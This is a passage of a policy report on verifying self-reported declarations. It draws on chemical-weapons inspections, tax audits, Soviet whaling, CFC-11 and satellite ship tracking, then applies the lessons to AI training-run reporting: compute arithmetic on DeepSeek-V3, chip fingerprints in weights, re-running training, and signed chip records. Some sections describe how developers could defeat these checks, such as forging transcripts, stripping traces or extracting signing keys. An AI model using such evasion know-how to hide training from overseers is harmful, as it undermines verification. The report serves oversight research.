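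The largest discovery came that May, when a team visiting high-priority sites found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. According to Syria's state news agency, some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, and some of the bombs matched those from two attacks in 2017 (Hammoud's *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (2026)). Russia's delegate to the Security Council objected that the OPCW had been too quick to assign blame. France's delegate thought the discovery was only the beginning (Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)).

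Syria then amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). In November Syria announced that it had also destroyed a chemical missile under OPCW supervision (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

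The number of records Syria handed over depended heavily on its government's attitude. Over its 25 visits, the assessment team had obtained more than 100 documents. By October 2026 the new government had handed over about 100,000, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), another report by the state agency. Inspectors had had the legal right to go anywhere since 2013, but the new government also wanted them to find things.

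The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), although in May it still considered its declaration of chemical weapons inaccurate and incomplete. A government needs some reward for reporting a predecessor's crimes, and Syria would have had less reason to cooperate if it had remained suspended until inspectors checked every site.

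### Libya's shells and Russia's Novichok

Libya joined the chemical treaty in 2004, soon after it agreed to give up its nuclear programme. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, which burns the skin and lungs, and inspectors monitored the stock. In late 2011, after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, the new government declared hundreds of artillery shells and a few aerial bombs filled with the same agent. Gaddafi's government had kept them out of its declaration. Inspectors confirmed the new declaration in early 2012, and Libya finished destroying its mustard agent in 2014.

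Gaddafi had gained a great deal by disarming, including an end to sanctions, and most of Libya's declaration was true. He may have kept the shells as insurance. A state can voluntarily disclose most of a programme and still hide part of it, and the accurate disclosures may make inspectors less suspicious of the rest of the declaration.

Russia's case is harder to interpret. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the last of its nearly 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The following March, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok agent, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison. In August 2020 another Novichok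 agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack, and Western governments blamed it for Navalny's poisoning, but Russia denies both.

The OPCW's confirmation covered only what Russia had declared. But the poisonings do not show that Russia was hiding a large stockpile in 2017, since a laboratory could later have made the few grams needed.

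The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including Novichok agents, but its lists did not include them until 2020, partly because governments feared publicising the formulas. Until then, the routine declarations and inspections based on those lists did not cover them. Much of what outsiders first learned about Novichok came from Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme and was arrested for describing it in the Russian press in the early 1990s.

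### Aum Shinrikyo

Both treaties place their duties on governments. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, made sarin at its compound near Mount Fuji. The group killed eight people with the gas in Matsumoto in June 1994, then at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. It also sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but used a harmless vaccine strain.

Japan belonged to the biological weapons treaty. The chemical weapons treaty was not yet in force, but it probably would have made no difference. Aum would not have told the government about its sarin factory, so the government could have filed an honest declaration that omitted it. The industry declarations would not have identified Aum as a customer either. Aum used front companies to buy ingredients, including phosphorus trichloride, which is on the chemical treaty's lists. But governments have to declare only the production,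 import and export of that chemical, not who uses it at home.

The warning about Aum Shinrikyo came from villagers near its compound, who complained of a foul smell in July 1994. Police later found traces of sarin's breakdown products in the soil. A newspaper published the finding on 1 January 1995, and the group hurriedly destroyed most of its sarin. Police were still preparing to raid the compound when Aum made a new batch and attacked the Tokyo subway. Reports from chemical suppliers about unusual customers might have led police to the compound sooner.

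## Where misreporting has been measured

Weapons inspectors rarely learn how much a state left out of its declarations, because they rarely find everything it hid. Researchers in other fields have measured misreporting by comparing self-reports with a second record of the same activity. American taxpayers misreport about 1% of their wages, while the Soviet Union failed to report about 94% of the humpback whales it killed in the Southern Hemisphere.

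### Tax returns in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) measures misreporting by auditing a random sample of individual tax returns. If it audited only suspicious returns, it would learn little about the rest. The sample for 2015 was about 14,200 returns, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office. The IRS has since cut the sample to about 4,000 a year to save money.

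The error rate depends heavily on whether anyone else tells the IRS about the income. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) gives these rates from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016:

| Type of income | Who else reports it | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | The employer, which also deducts tax before paying | 1% |
| Interest, dividends, pensions and some benefits | The bank, company, pension fund or agency that paid | 6% |
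| Income from sole proprietorships, farms and rent | Few or none | 55% |

Suppose a nurse and a self-employed plumber each earn $60,000. The hospital reports the nurse's pay to the IRS, so a computer can spot the difference if she declares only $40,000. The plumber's customers report nothing. At the average misreporting rates, the nurse would declare $59,400 and the plumber $27,000.

Misreporting varies widely around the average. GAO calculated that 28% of people with income from a sole proprietorship reported it correctly, 65% understated it, by about $13,500 on average, and 7.5% overstated it. These figures cover only the errors that examiners found.

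Examiners also miss a great deal. The IRS adjusts for this by comparing examiners with one another and estimating what the best of them would have found on every return. This adjustment raises the estimated tax lost each year through underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion. For sole proprietors, it raises the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion, so more than half of the adjusted figure is money no examiner found. The true figure could be higher, because the method cannot correct for tricks that every examiner misses, or lower, if some examiners see errors that aren't there. In one trial, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed the same returns as ordinary examiners and generally identified different problems.

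In its latest figures, published in October 2024, the IRS projected that Americans failed to pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes on time, about 15% of what they owed. It assumed that people misreported at the same rates as in 2014 to 2016, so the figures are not new evidence about honesty. The next update was due in autumn 2025 but had not appeared by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026).

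Much of the misreporting may be accidental, and the IRS cannot reliably separate mistakes from lies. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that deliberate fraud costs the government $116 billion to $304 billion a year, or 2% to 6% of the tax owed. The IRS does not estimate the tax lost on income from crime. Criminals are the taxpayers most like a hostile actor, so even the 55% rate is weak evidence of how a hostile actor would report.

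### An audit experiment in Denmark

Another possible explanation for the American rates is that people who want to cheat choose to work for themselves. Employers' reports would then account for less of the honesty in wage reporting.

A Danish experiment makes this less likely to be the main reason. Kleven and colleagues studied more than 40,000 income tax filers for *Unwilling or unable to cheat* (2010). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The audits showed that people had evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and 37% of the income that only they reported. Many people have both kinds of income, such as a salary and earnings from a small business, so the same person can report one honestly and cheat on the other.

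Third parties reported 95% of all income in Denmark. Danes hid only 0.3% of that income, but they hid 37% of the income that nobody else reported. The overall evasion rate was therefore only about 2% (0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37%). It was low because third parties reported most income, so it is not evidence that Danes were unusually honest.

The following year, the tax authority sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning of a possible audit. People who received a letter declared more self-reported income, and the increase was larger when the letter gave a higher chance of an audit. People who had already been audited also declared more. This fits the condition given earlier, that an actor is more likely to report truthfully when it expects officials to discover an omission.

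Third-party reports work well for wages partly because employers have little reason to understate them. Employers can deduct wages from their taxable profit, so understating wages would raise their tax bill. If an employer and a worker agree on cash payments with no paperwork, there is no third-party report.

### The Soviet whaling fleets

The Soviet Union signed the international whaling convention in 1946. Members agreed to limits on which whales they could kill and how many, and reported their catches to a central statistics office. From 1948 Soviet fleets broke the limits on a huge scale and filed false figures. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* describes captains disguising ships and tampering with scientific data.

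*Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) compares official catch reports with the true catches. Over 40 years in the Antarctic, the Soviet Union reported killing 185,778 whales but killed at least 338,336. The difference is about 152,600, or 45% of the true total. Adding at least 30,000 illegal kills in the North Pacific gives an estimate of roughly 180,000 worldwide.

The lies were worst for some of the species that most needed protection. The Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere, but the true number was nearly 18 times as high, according to Pacific Standard. Scientists used the reported catches to estimate whale populations and safe catch levels. False figures therefore did more harm than missing ones would have, because scientists would at least have known from a gap in the statistics that something was wrong.

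Whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand ran out of humpbacks in the early 1960s, which was a sign of trouble, but outsiders could not tell who had killed the whales. From 1972, international observers sailed with the Soviet factory ships, which processed the catch at sea, but Ivashchenko and colleagues note that the illegal killing continued.

The deception became public after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993 Alexei Yablokov, an environmental adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, described it to about 1,500 scientists at a conference on marine mammals. In *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the Soviet whale scientist Berzin, the editors call the speech in effect "a national confession". Berzin had objected to the whaling in official documents for years, but the authorities had stamped the documents secret.

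Catch records later supported Yablokov's account with numbers. The fleets had production targets to meet and had sent accurate catch figures to Moscow. According to the same 2011 paper, Soviet biologists preserved much of this material, and a group of Russian scientists used it to publish the true Antarctic catches. Ivashchenko later recovered many of the North Pacific figures from state archives in Vladivostok, according to Clapham's column in the Vashon Beachcomber, an American local newspaper.

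South Africa's enrichment plant also kept the records that inspectors later needed. Large operations need accurate records to run, even when their owners lie to outsiders. An AI developer will probably also know how much computation its secret training run used, but outsiders can learn from its logs only if someone keeps them and hands them over, which took more than 40 years in the Soviet case.

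### A gas that nobody reported

Manufacturers once used the gas CFC-11 in refrigerators and insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, so countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase it out, with the last deadline in 2010. Governments report their production to the treaty's secretariat each year, and the amount they reported had fallen almost to zero.

Scientists can check the reports against the air. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about 2% of the world's CFC-11 each year, which gives a simple balance:

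emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the atmospheric total

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of the gas, and sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been 50,000 tonnes. If the fall then slows to 35,000 tonnes a year, emissions must have risen to about 65,000. Some emissions are normal because old foam leaks the gas for decades, but these leaks should shrink as the gas in the foam runs out.

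In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US government's atmospheric agency, reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed after 2012, and estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), this suggested that somebody was secretly making the gas again, because countries were reporting almost no production.

The global measurements could not show where the extra CFC emissions came from. In 2019, another team combined computer models of the weather with readings from monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which lie downwind of China. The team found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more from 2014 to 2017 than before, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.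 That accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

China then cracked down on illegal production, and atmospheric concentrations resumed their faster decline (Inside Climate News, *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, February 2021). Global emissions fell during 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China also fell (NOAA, *Factsheet for two papers*, 2021). This is one of the clearest cases of outside measurement exposing a gap in countries' reports and helping to close it.

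China may have honestly reported what its officials knew. The hidden production probably took place in private factories that evaded Chinese inspectors, much as Aum Shinrikyo hid its sarin from the Japanese government. Beijing could find and punish those factories without exposing any programme of its own. A government that had ordered the production would have had much less reason to help.

The reports also helped in this case. Without them, scientists would still have seen emissions rise, but they would have had less reason to suspect illegal production. However, about six years passed between the start of the increase and the first announcement, whereas a large training run can finish in three months.

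### Fishing vessels that do not appear on the map

Many ships carry a radio system called AIS, which broadcasts their identity and position to help avoid collisions. Receivers on land and in space pick up the signals, and anyone can use them to follow ships online. An AIS signal is a kind of declaration, which a crew can withhold by switching off the transmitter.

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo et al., 2024) compared these signals with satellite images of the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. The researchers trained AI models to find vessels in radar and optical images from two European satellite systems (Mongabay, *AI and satellite data map true scale of untracked fishing*, 2024). Radar can detect a metal ship at night or through cloud. The researchers then checked whether the vessels they found had also broadcast their positions.

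"Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea" found that 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking. The missing share was much smaller for transport and energy vessels, at 21% to 30% of their activity. Much of the untracked fishing was around Africa and South and South-East Asia.

These untracked vessels were not necessarily breaking the law. According to Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world's industrial fishing vessels are hidden*, the law does not require every boat to broadcast. The rules vary by country and boat size, and some vessels report to their own governments through systems the public cannot see. But the researchers found many untracked vessels inside protected marine areas, where fishing may be illegal.

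Because of these gaps, tracking data suggested that Asia and Europe had similar amounts of fishing, but satellite images showed that seven in ten fishing vessels were in Asia and only one in ten was in Europe. This is partly because the European Union requires its larger fishing boats to broadcast their positions. A list of AI training runs based on developers' declarations could similarly mislead officials by making activity look concentrated in the countries with the strictest reporting laws.

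Satellites can reveal an undeclared ship but not how many fish are in its hold. To check a catch report, someone has to inspect the ship or count the fish as they are unloaded.

### Paying the auditors in Gujarat

A government that cannot check every report itself may ask private auditors to do it. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

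In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year trial with 473 plants. Some plants, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate teams repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

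Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution, probably because they expected the regulator to see the true figures.

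The experiment changed several things at once, so Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each change contributed to the improvement. Random assignment may have achieved little without the repeat visits, for instance. But the comparison shows that outside auditors are not automatically independent, which matters for any law that requires AI companies to undergo audits.

The clustering could also have led a regulator to suspect cheating from the reports alone, because real pollution levels do not naturally bunch just below a legal limit. Similarly, if many AI developers declared runs of slightly under 10^26 operations, officials would have reason to look more closely. They could not be sure of cheating, though, because a developer can lawfully design a run to stay below the threshold, and so few companies train models of that size that a cluster might be chance.

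### What the cases have in common

In each case, someone found the misreporting by comparing the reports with other evidence. The cases differ in who controlled that evidence and whether anyone could punish the people reporting.

| Case | Independent record | Who controls it | Could officials punish false reports? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American wages | Employers' reports | Employers | Yes | 1% of income |
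| American sole proprietors | Little until an audit | Mostly the taxpayer | Yes | 55% of income |
| Danish self-reported income | Little until an audit | Mostly the taxpayer | Yes | 37% of income |
| Soviet whaling | None at the time; secret catch figures later | The Soviet state | No | 45% of Antarctic whales |
| CFC-11 | Air measurements | Scientists in several countries | China could punish factories | About 13,000 tonnes a year |
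| Fishing vessels | Satellite images | Space agencies and researchers | Only where the law requires tracking | 72% to 76% of vessels |
| Gujarat factories | Repeat measurements | The researchers' teams | Yes | 7% of plants reported over the limit; 59% found |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank people by honesty. But the threat of punishment did not produce accurate reports on its own. American sole proprietors can face fines and prison, yet they misreport more than half their income. Wage earners report to the same tax authority far more accurately, because their employers have already told it what they earned.

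An independent record also needs someone willing and able to act on it. The scientists who measured CFC-11 could not close factories, but China could. If outsiders had proved in 1965 that Soviet whale catch reports were false, no court could have fined the Soviet Union, and the whaling commission had no police force to stop its ships.

The tax figures support the sceptics' weak claim but not their strong one. Even sole proprietors declare almost half their income, and the IRS can start an audit from an incomplete return. The whaling figures are more worrying, because scientists treated them as real data for decades.

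### How much carries over to AI training

A company that trains AI on chips rented from an independent cloud provider is roughly like the nurse, provided the law requires the cloud provider to report. A company that trains in its own data centre is more like the plumber, since it holds most of the detailed records itself. Its electricity and chip suppliers hold some evidence, but neither needs to know what the chips computed.

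Third-party reports would also be less precise for AI than for wages. An employer knows a salary to the dollar, but a cloud provider can only roughly estimate a run's size from chip counts and dates. The provider's report could expose a customer who falsely claimed to have trained nothing, but it might not show whether a run used 8 × 10^25 operations or 1.2 × 10^26.

AI training also leaves nothing in the air that is as easy to measure as CFC-11. Scientists can measure the world's total emissions of that gas without knowing where the factories are. Nobody has an equivalent measurement of the world's total training compute, so officials cannot subtract the declared runs from it to find how much went unreported.

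Evidence from taxpayers and factories applies best to a domestic AI company, which a government can inspect and fine. It is weak evidence about states, because a state can control both the report and the third parties who would corroborate it. The IRS trusts an employer's figures because the employer does not normally conspire with its workers. A government running a secret AI programme could own the laboratory, the data centre and the power company, and order all of them to give the same false account. The Soviet Union controlled its whaling ships and the biologists aboard them in this way.

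A state may also have far more to gain from misreporting than a taxpayer does. A plumber who hides $33,000 of income saves perhaps $10,000 in tax, and a modest chance of a heavy penalty can outweigh that. No fine is likely to outweigh what a state could gain from a covert programme.

Tax authorities can measure cheating because they can draw a random sample from millions of returns. Officials could not calculate a comparable rate of misreporting for AI, because only a few dozen organisations can afford the largest training runs and a sample of reported runs would not include secret ones.

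## Checking whether a declared training run is described truthfully

Officials can test the declarations they receive, although they cannot sample secret runs. Some tests need only the declaration and simple arithmetic, and others use the published model. The strongest tests require the developer to give access to its records or data centre.

### Arithmetic on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with an unusually full account of the training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed. An outsider can compare the two halves of this account:

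- From the model: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations
- From the hardware: 2.788 million hours × 3,600 = 10^10 chip-seconds
- Speed needed: 3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 10^10 = 3.3 × 10^14 operations per chip per second

That is about a third of the chip's peak speed in the 16-bit format, well within the usual range. DeepSeek did much of the work in an 8-bit format, which doubles the peak. Measured against that higher peak, the chips ran at about a sixth of their maximum speed, which is also believable.

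A careless lie would fail this test. If DeepSeek had claimed only 400,000 chip-hours for the same model and data, each chip would have had to perform 2.3 × 10^15 operations a second, which is more than an H800 can do even in 8-bit arithmetic.

Outsiders can also check the parameter count, because DeepSeek published the model. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) adds up the parameters layer by layer. Most layers contain 257 small sub-networks of about 44 million parameters each, and each token passes through only nine of them. The nine used in each of these layers, plus the other parts of the model that every token uses, total roughly 37 billion parameters, as DeepSeek reported.

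Nobody outside the company can directly count the tokens or chip-hours. If DeepSeek had used 29.6 trillion tokens and 5.576 million chip-hours but reported half of each, the implied speed would still be a third of the chips' peak, so the calculation would not reveal the false figures. Officials might become suspicious if a model performed much better than its declared compute would predict, but distillation or better training methods could also explain the difference.

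The arithmetic also covers only the run that DeepSeek chose to describe. That run's 2.788 million chip-hours take 57 days on 2,048 chips. If DeepSeek had the cluster for a year, the declared run used about 16% of its time, and the calculation does not show what the chips did for the rest.

Some claims include too little information to check. A Huawei-led team said it had further trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Huawei chips. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, the team did not say how long the run lasted or how efficiently the cluster ran. Without those figures, an official cannot calculate how much computation the run used.

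### The $6 million figure

DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million by assuming that each chip-hour rented for $2. Few people outside the industry noticed the figure until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. On 27 January Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Many commentators took the $5.576 million as the full cost of building a leading AI model.

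*How DeepSeek Did It* recounts that sceptics objected to DeepSeek's reported training cost for V3 because it left out salaries, data, failed runs and other research. But DeepSeek had stated in the original paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Interconnects later added a correction to *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an early critique of the figure, clarifying that its complaint was mostly about the public's reaction.

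The argument mattered because people were using the figure to judge American export controls. Commentators had concluded from the figure that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI industry and that strong AI does not require large numbers of advanced chips. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen saw some merit in the first conclusion but rejected the second.

DeepSeek disclosed a little more in September 2025, in material accompanying a *Nature* paper. Turning V3 into R1 had cost about another $294,000, and the company had used older A100 chips for some preparatory work. Both facts were consistent with the earlier paper, but nobody could have worked them out from it.

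The $6 million figure is therefore probably accurate for the narrow set of costs it covers. It adds no evidence beyond the chip-hours, because it is just the chip-hours multiplied by an assumed hourly price. At $4 an hour, the same run would have "cost" $11 million. A government that wants to know what a company can build next should ask for the chip-hours and, separately, about everything the company left out of the figure.

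### Reading the chip from the published weights

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found a way to use a model's weights to infer what type of chip had created them, even though the developers had not disclosed it. He reported this in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs, the nonprofit he leads.

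Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers generated from a single number, called a seed. The same seed on the same kind of chip always gives the same result. Many parallel workers on the chip, called threads, split this job. Each thread has its own sequence of numbers, so the arrangement of the starting values depends on how many threads the chip uses. With three threads, for example, the fourth position in the model gets the first thread's second number, but with four threads it gets the fourth thread's first number.

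The number of threads depends in turn on the number of processor cores, with 2,048 threads for each core when the job is large enough. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives the counts:

| Nvidia chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, H800 (the Hopper generation) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

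Training then changes most of the weights, but those for words that never appeared in the training data keep almost exactly their starting values, and many others remain faintly related to theirs. DePue tried trillions of combinations of seed and layout, picked the one that best reproduced these traces, and tested it on weights not used in the search. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the group also reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips.

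Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, which American companies cannot export to China without a licence. Earlier models from the same four developers matched Hopper chips. Among about 6 trillion combinations, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above the average. The strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

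Even a match that strong could still mislead, because another chip can produce the same layout. Owen explains that AMD's MI300X, which the United States also restricts, can run with 148 or 152 of its processing units switched on. To tell Nvidia's chips from AMD's, DePue's group looked for values that the two calculate slightly differently. It found 377 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, of which 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. AMD chips are very unlikely for those models, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an odd way, but the group has not ruled them out.

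The best evidence for the method comes from models whose hardware was already public. Developers had named the chips behind 24 of the models that Unemployment Labs tested, and the method's results matched their reports every time. One of these models was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose developers reported using GB200s for part of the training. The method's error rate on models like these is probably below one in eight, since a method with that error rate would get all 24 right only about 4% of the time. However, these developers had no known reason to disguise their hardware, while a hostile actor would have one.

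### What the fingerprint leaves open

The traces come from the chip that created the starting values, a step that uses very little of the total computing. A developer could create them on one machine and train on another, so the traces are evidence that Blackwell chips did the training, but not proof. They also don't show where the chips were, how the developers got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. A Chinese company can rent Blackwell chips in a foreign data centre without importing any.

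The method cannot count chips either, so Unemployment Labs estimated the number from the size of each model and of its training data, using the formula above. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 was 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. The best estimate for Kimi K3 was 2,000 to 3,000 (the figure used in the earlier threshold calculation), but the full range was 1,000 to 8,000.

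The four developers do not appear to have replied to the analysis, but other evidence supports parts of it. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that American officials had already said Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. When The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips, DeepSeek did not comment and Nvidia called the idea "far-fetched" (China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). A year later, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026).

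Other researchers can repeat the analysis because the weights are public. The method is useless against unpublished models, which include any that a covert state programme is likely to train. Now that DePue has explained the method, a developer that wants to hide which hardware it used has a reason to remove the traces before publishing.

### Silence, not false statements

A hostile developer might have been expected to name a legal chip and hope that nobody could check. There is no sign that any of these four did. Unemployment Labs marked the models in its main table for which the developer had named a chip:

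| Developer | Earlier models | Later models matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: named the H800 | V4-Flash, V4-Pro: no chip named |
| Moonshot | K2, K2.5: named the H800 | K3, K3.1-Pro: no chip named |
| MiniMax | M2.7: no chip named | M3: no chip named |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash: no chip named | Ling-3.1-flash: no chip named |

DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have stopped naming their chips at about the time they moved to Blackwell. The table shows no such change for MiniMax and Ant Group, since it records no disclosure for their Hopper models either. Many other developers don't name their chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* looked at the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site and found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of them. A developer that used to name its chips and then stops is a better lead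 than silence alone, which would give an official more than 1,600 models to investigate.

DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it had validated one part of its software, a method for overlapping calculation with communication, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. This can be true whichever chips DeepSeek used for training. But eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) presented the release as a move away from Nvidia, and Tom's Hardware described V4-Pro as the first DeepSeek model built around Huawei's chips from the outset. As with the $6 million, readers drew a conclusion that DeepSeek had not stated. According to DePue's analysis, V4-Pro's starting values came from an Nvidia GB200 or GB300.

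Meituan, another Chinese company, made a much clearer claim. It said it had trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", meaning clusters of specialised non-Nvidia chips, and DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in the weights. That fits Meituan's account, but it is weaker evidence than a positive match, because traces can be missing for other reasons. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips could plausibly have trained the model.

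Developers made all these statements voluntarily, so those that named no chip broke no disclosure rule. If a government required developers to name the chips used for each run, a developer with something to hide would have to refuse or lie. Officials could then check any answer against the model's weights, as inspectors checked North Korea's account of its plutonium.

### Re-running part of the training

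The remaining checks need the developer's cooperation. Yonadav Shavit set out the best-known scheme in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* A developer would keep a training transcript containing the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. An inspector would pick two consecutive copies and repeat the training between them to see whether the first turns into the second. Chips would also occasionally log a short code calculated from the weights in their memory, so that inspectors could check the transcript against what the chips had been running.

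Repeating everything would cost as much as the original run, so the inspector takes a sample. Suppose DeepSeek had saved 1,000 copies of V3 during training. Each stretch between copies would take about 2,800 chip-hours, and repeating 30 of them would cost around $170,000 at $2 an hour. If a tenth of the stretches were false, the chance of catching at least one would be 96%:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.9^30 = 0.96

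If only one stretch were false, the chance of detecting it would fall to 3%. But a developer hiding half its training in a single stretch would have to show the weights changing enormously in less than an hour and a half, the time 2,048 chips take to do 2,800 chip-hours of work. Jia and colleagues, who proposed a similar scheme called "proof of learning" in 2021, therefore had the inspector check the largest changes first.

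A developer could also hide earlier training by starting its transcript with a partly trained model and calling those weights random. An inspector can rule this out by asking for the seed and regenerating the starting values. DePue's analysis suggests that this check is useful. Kimi K3.1-Pro turned out to have the same seed as K3, which suggests that it is the same model with more training and not a fresh run.

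Two honest runs rarely match exactly. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and the differences grow as training continues. The inspector therefore has to allow some mismatch. From 2022, other researchers showed that a forger could exploit this allowance to pass off false transcripts. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got exact matches between different types of chip by recording how the original run had rounded its numbers. The largest language model they tested was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud had also used small models to test ways of checking what data a developer had trained on.

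Large developers may be solving part of this problem for their own convenience. DeepSeek built V4's software so that the same calculation gives identical results down to the last bit, which makes faults easier to trace. That should also make a re-run easier to judge, at least on the same type of chip. No outside inspector is publicly known to have re-run part of any training run near 10^25 operations.

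Secrecy may be the greater difficulty. An inspector who repeats the training needs the data and the code, which are what a developer most wants to protect, and a state would see the same danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. Repeating the training also does not show how the data was produced. If another model wrote much of it, the transcript contains the text but not the computation used to generate it.

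### Signed records from chips

A chip could instead record how much work it does and when, and sign that record with a secret key the manufacturer had put inside it. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody had altered it since. The developer would hand over the record and keep its data and code private.

Arithmetic cannot show whether DeepSeek's 2,048 chips spent the other 84% of the year idle, on small jobs or on a second large run, but an inspector could tell from these signed records if they covered every chip for the whole year.

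Part of the technology is already on sale. Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100 can sign a statement that they are genuine and running approved software. Customers use this to check that a cloud provider has not tampered with the machine holding their data. The signed statement does not include a trustworthy count of the operations in a training run. Chips with the proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would go further, but there is no public sign that any manufacturer sells them.

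The existing version protects a customer from a dishonest cloud provider, but training reports would need protection from the chip's owner. This is harder because the owner keeps the machine in its own building and has as much time as it likes to tamper with it. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could use less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from its processors, then forge statements that also covered an attached Nvidia chip. A commercial laboratory might not take that risk to understate a training run, but a state programme could afford far more than $1,000, so inspectors would also need seals, cameras or surprise visits to show that nobody had opened the machines.

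### Measuring the network and the power supply

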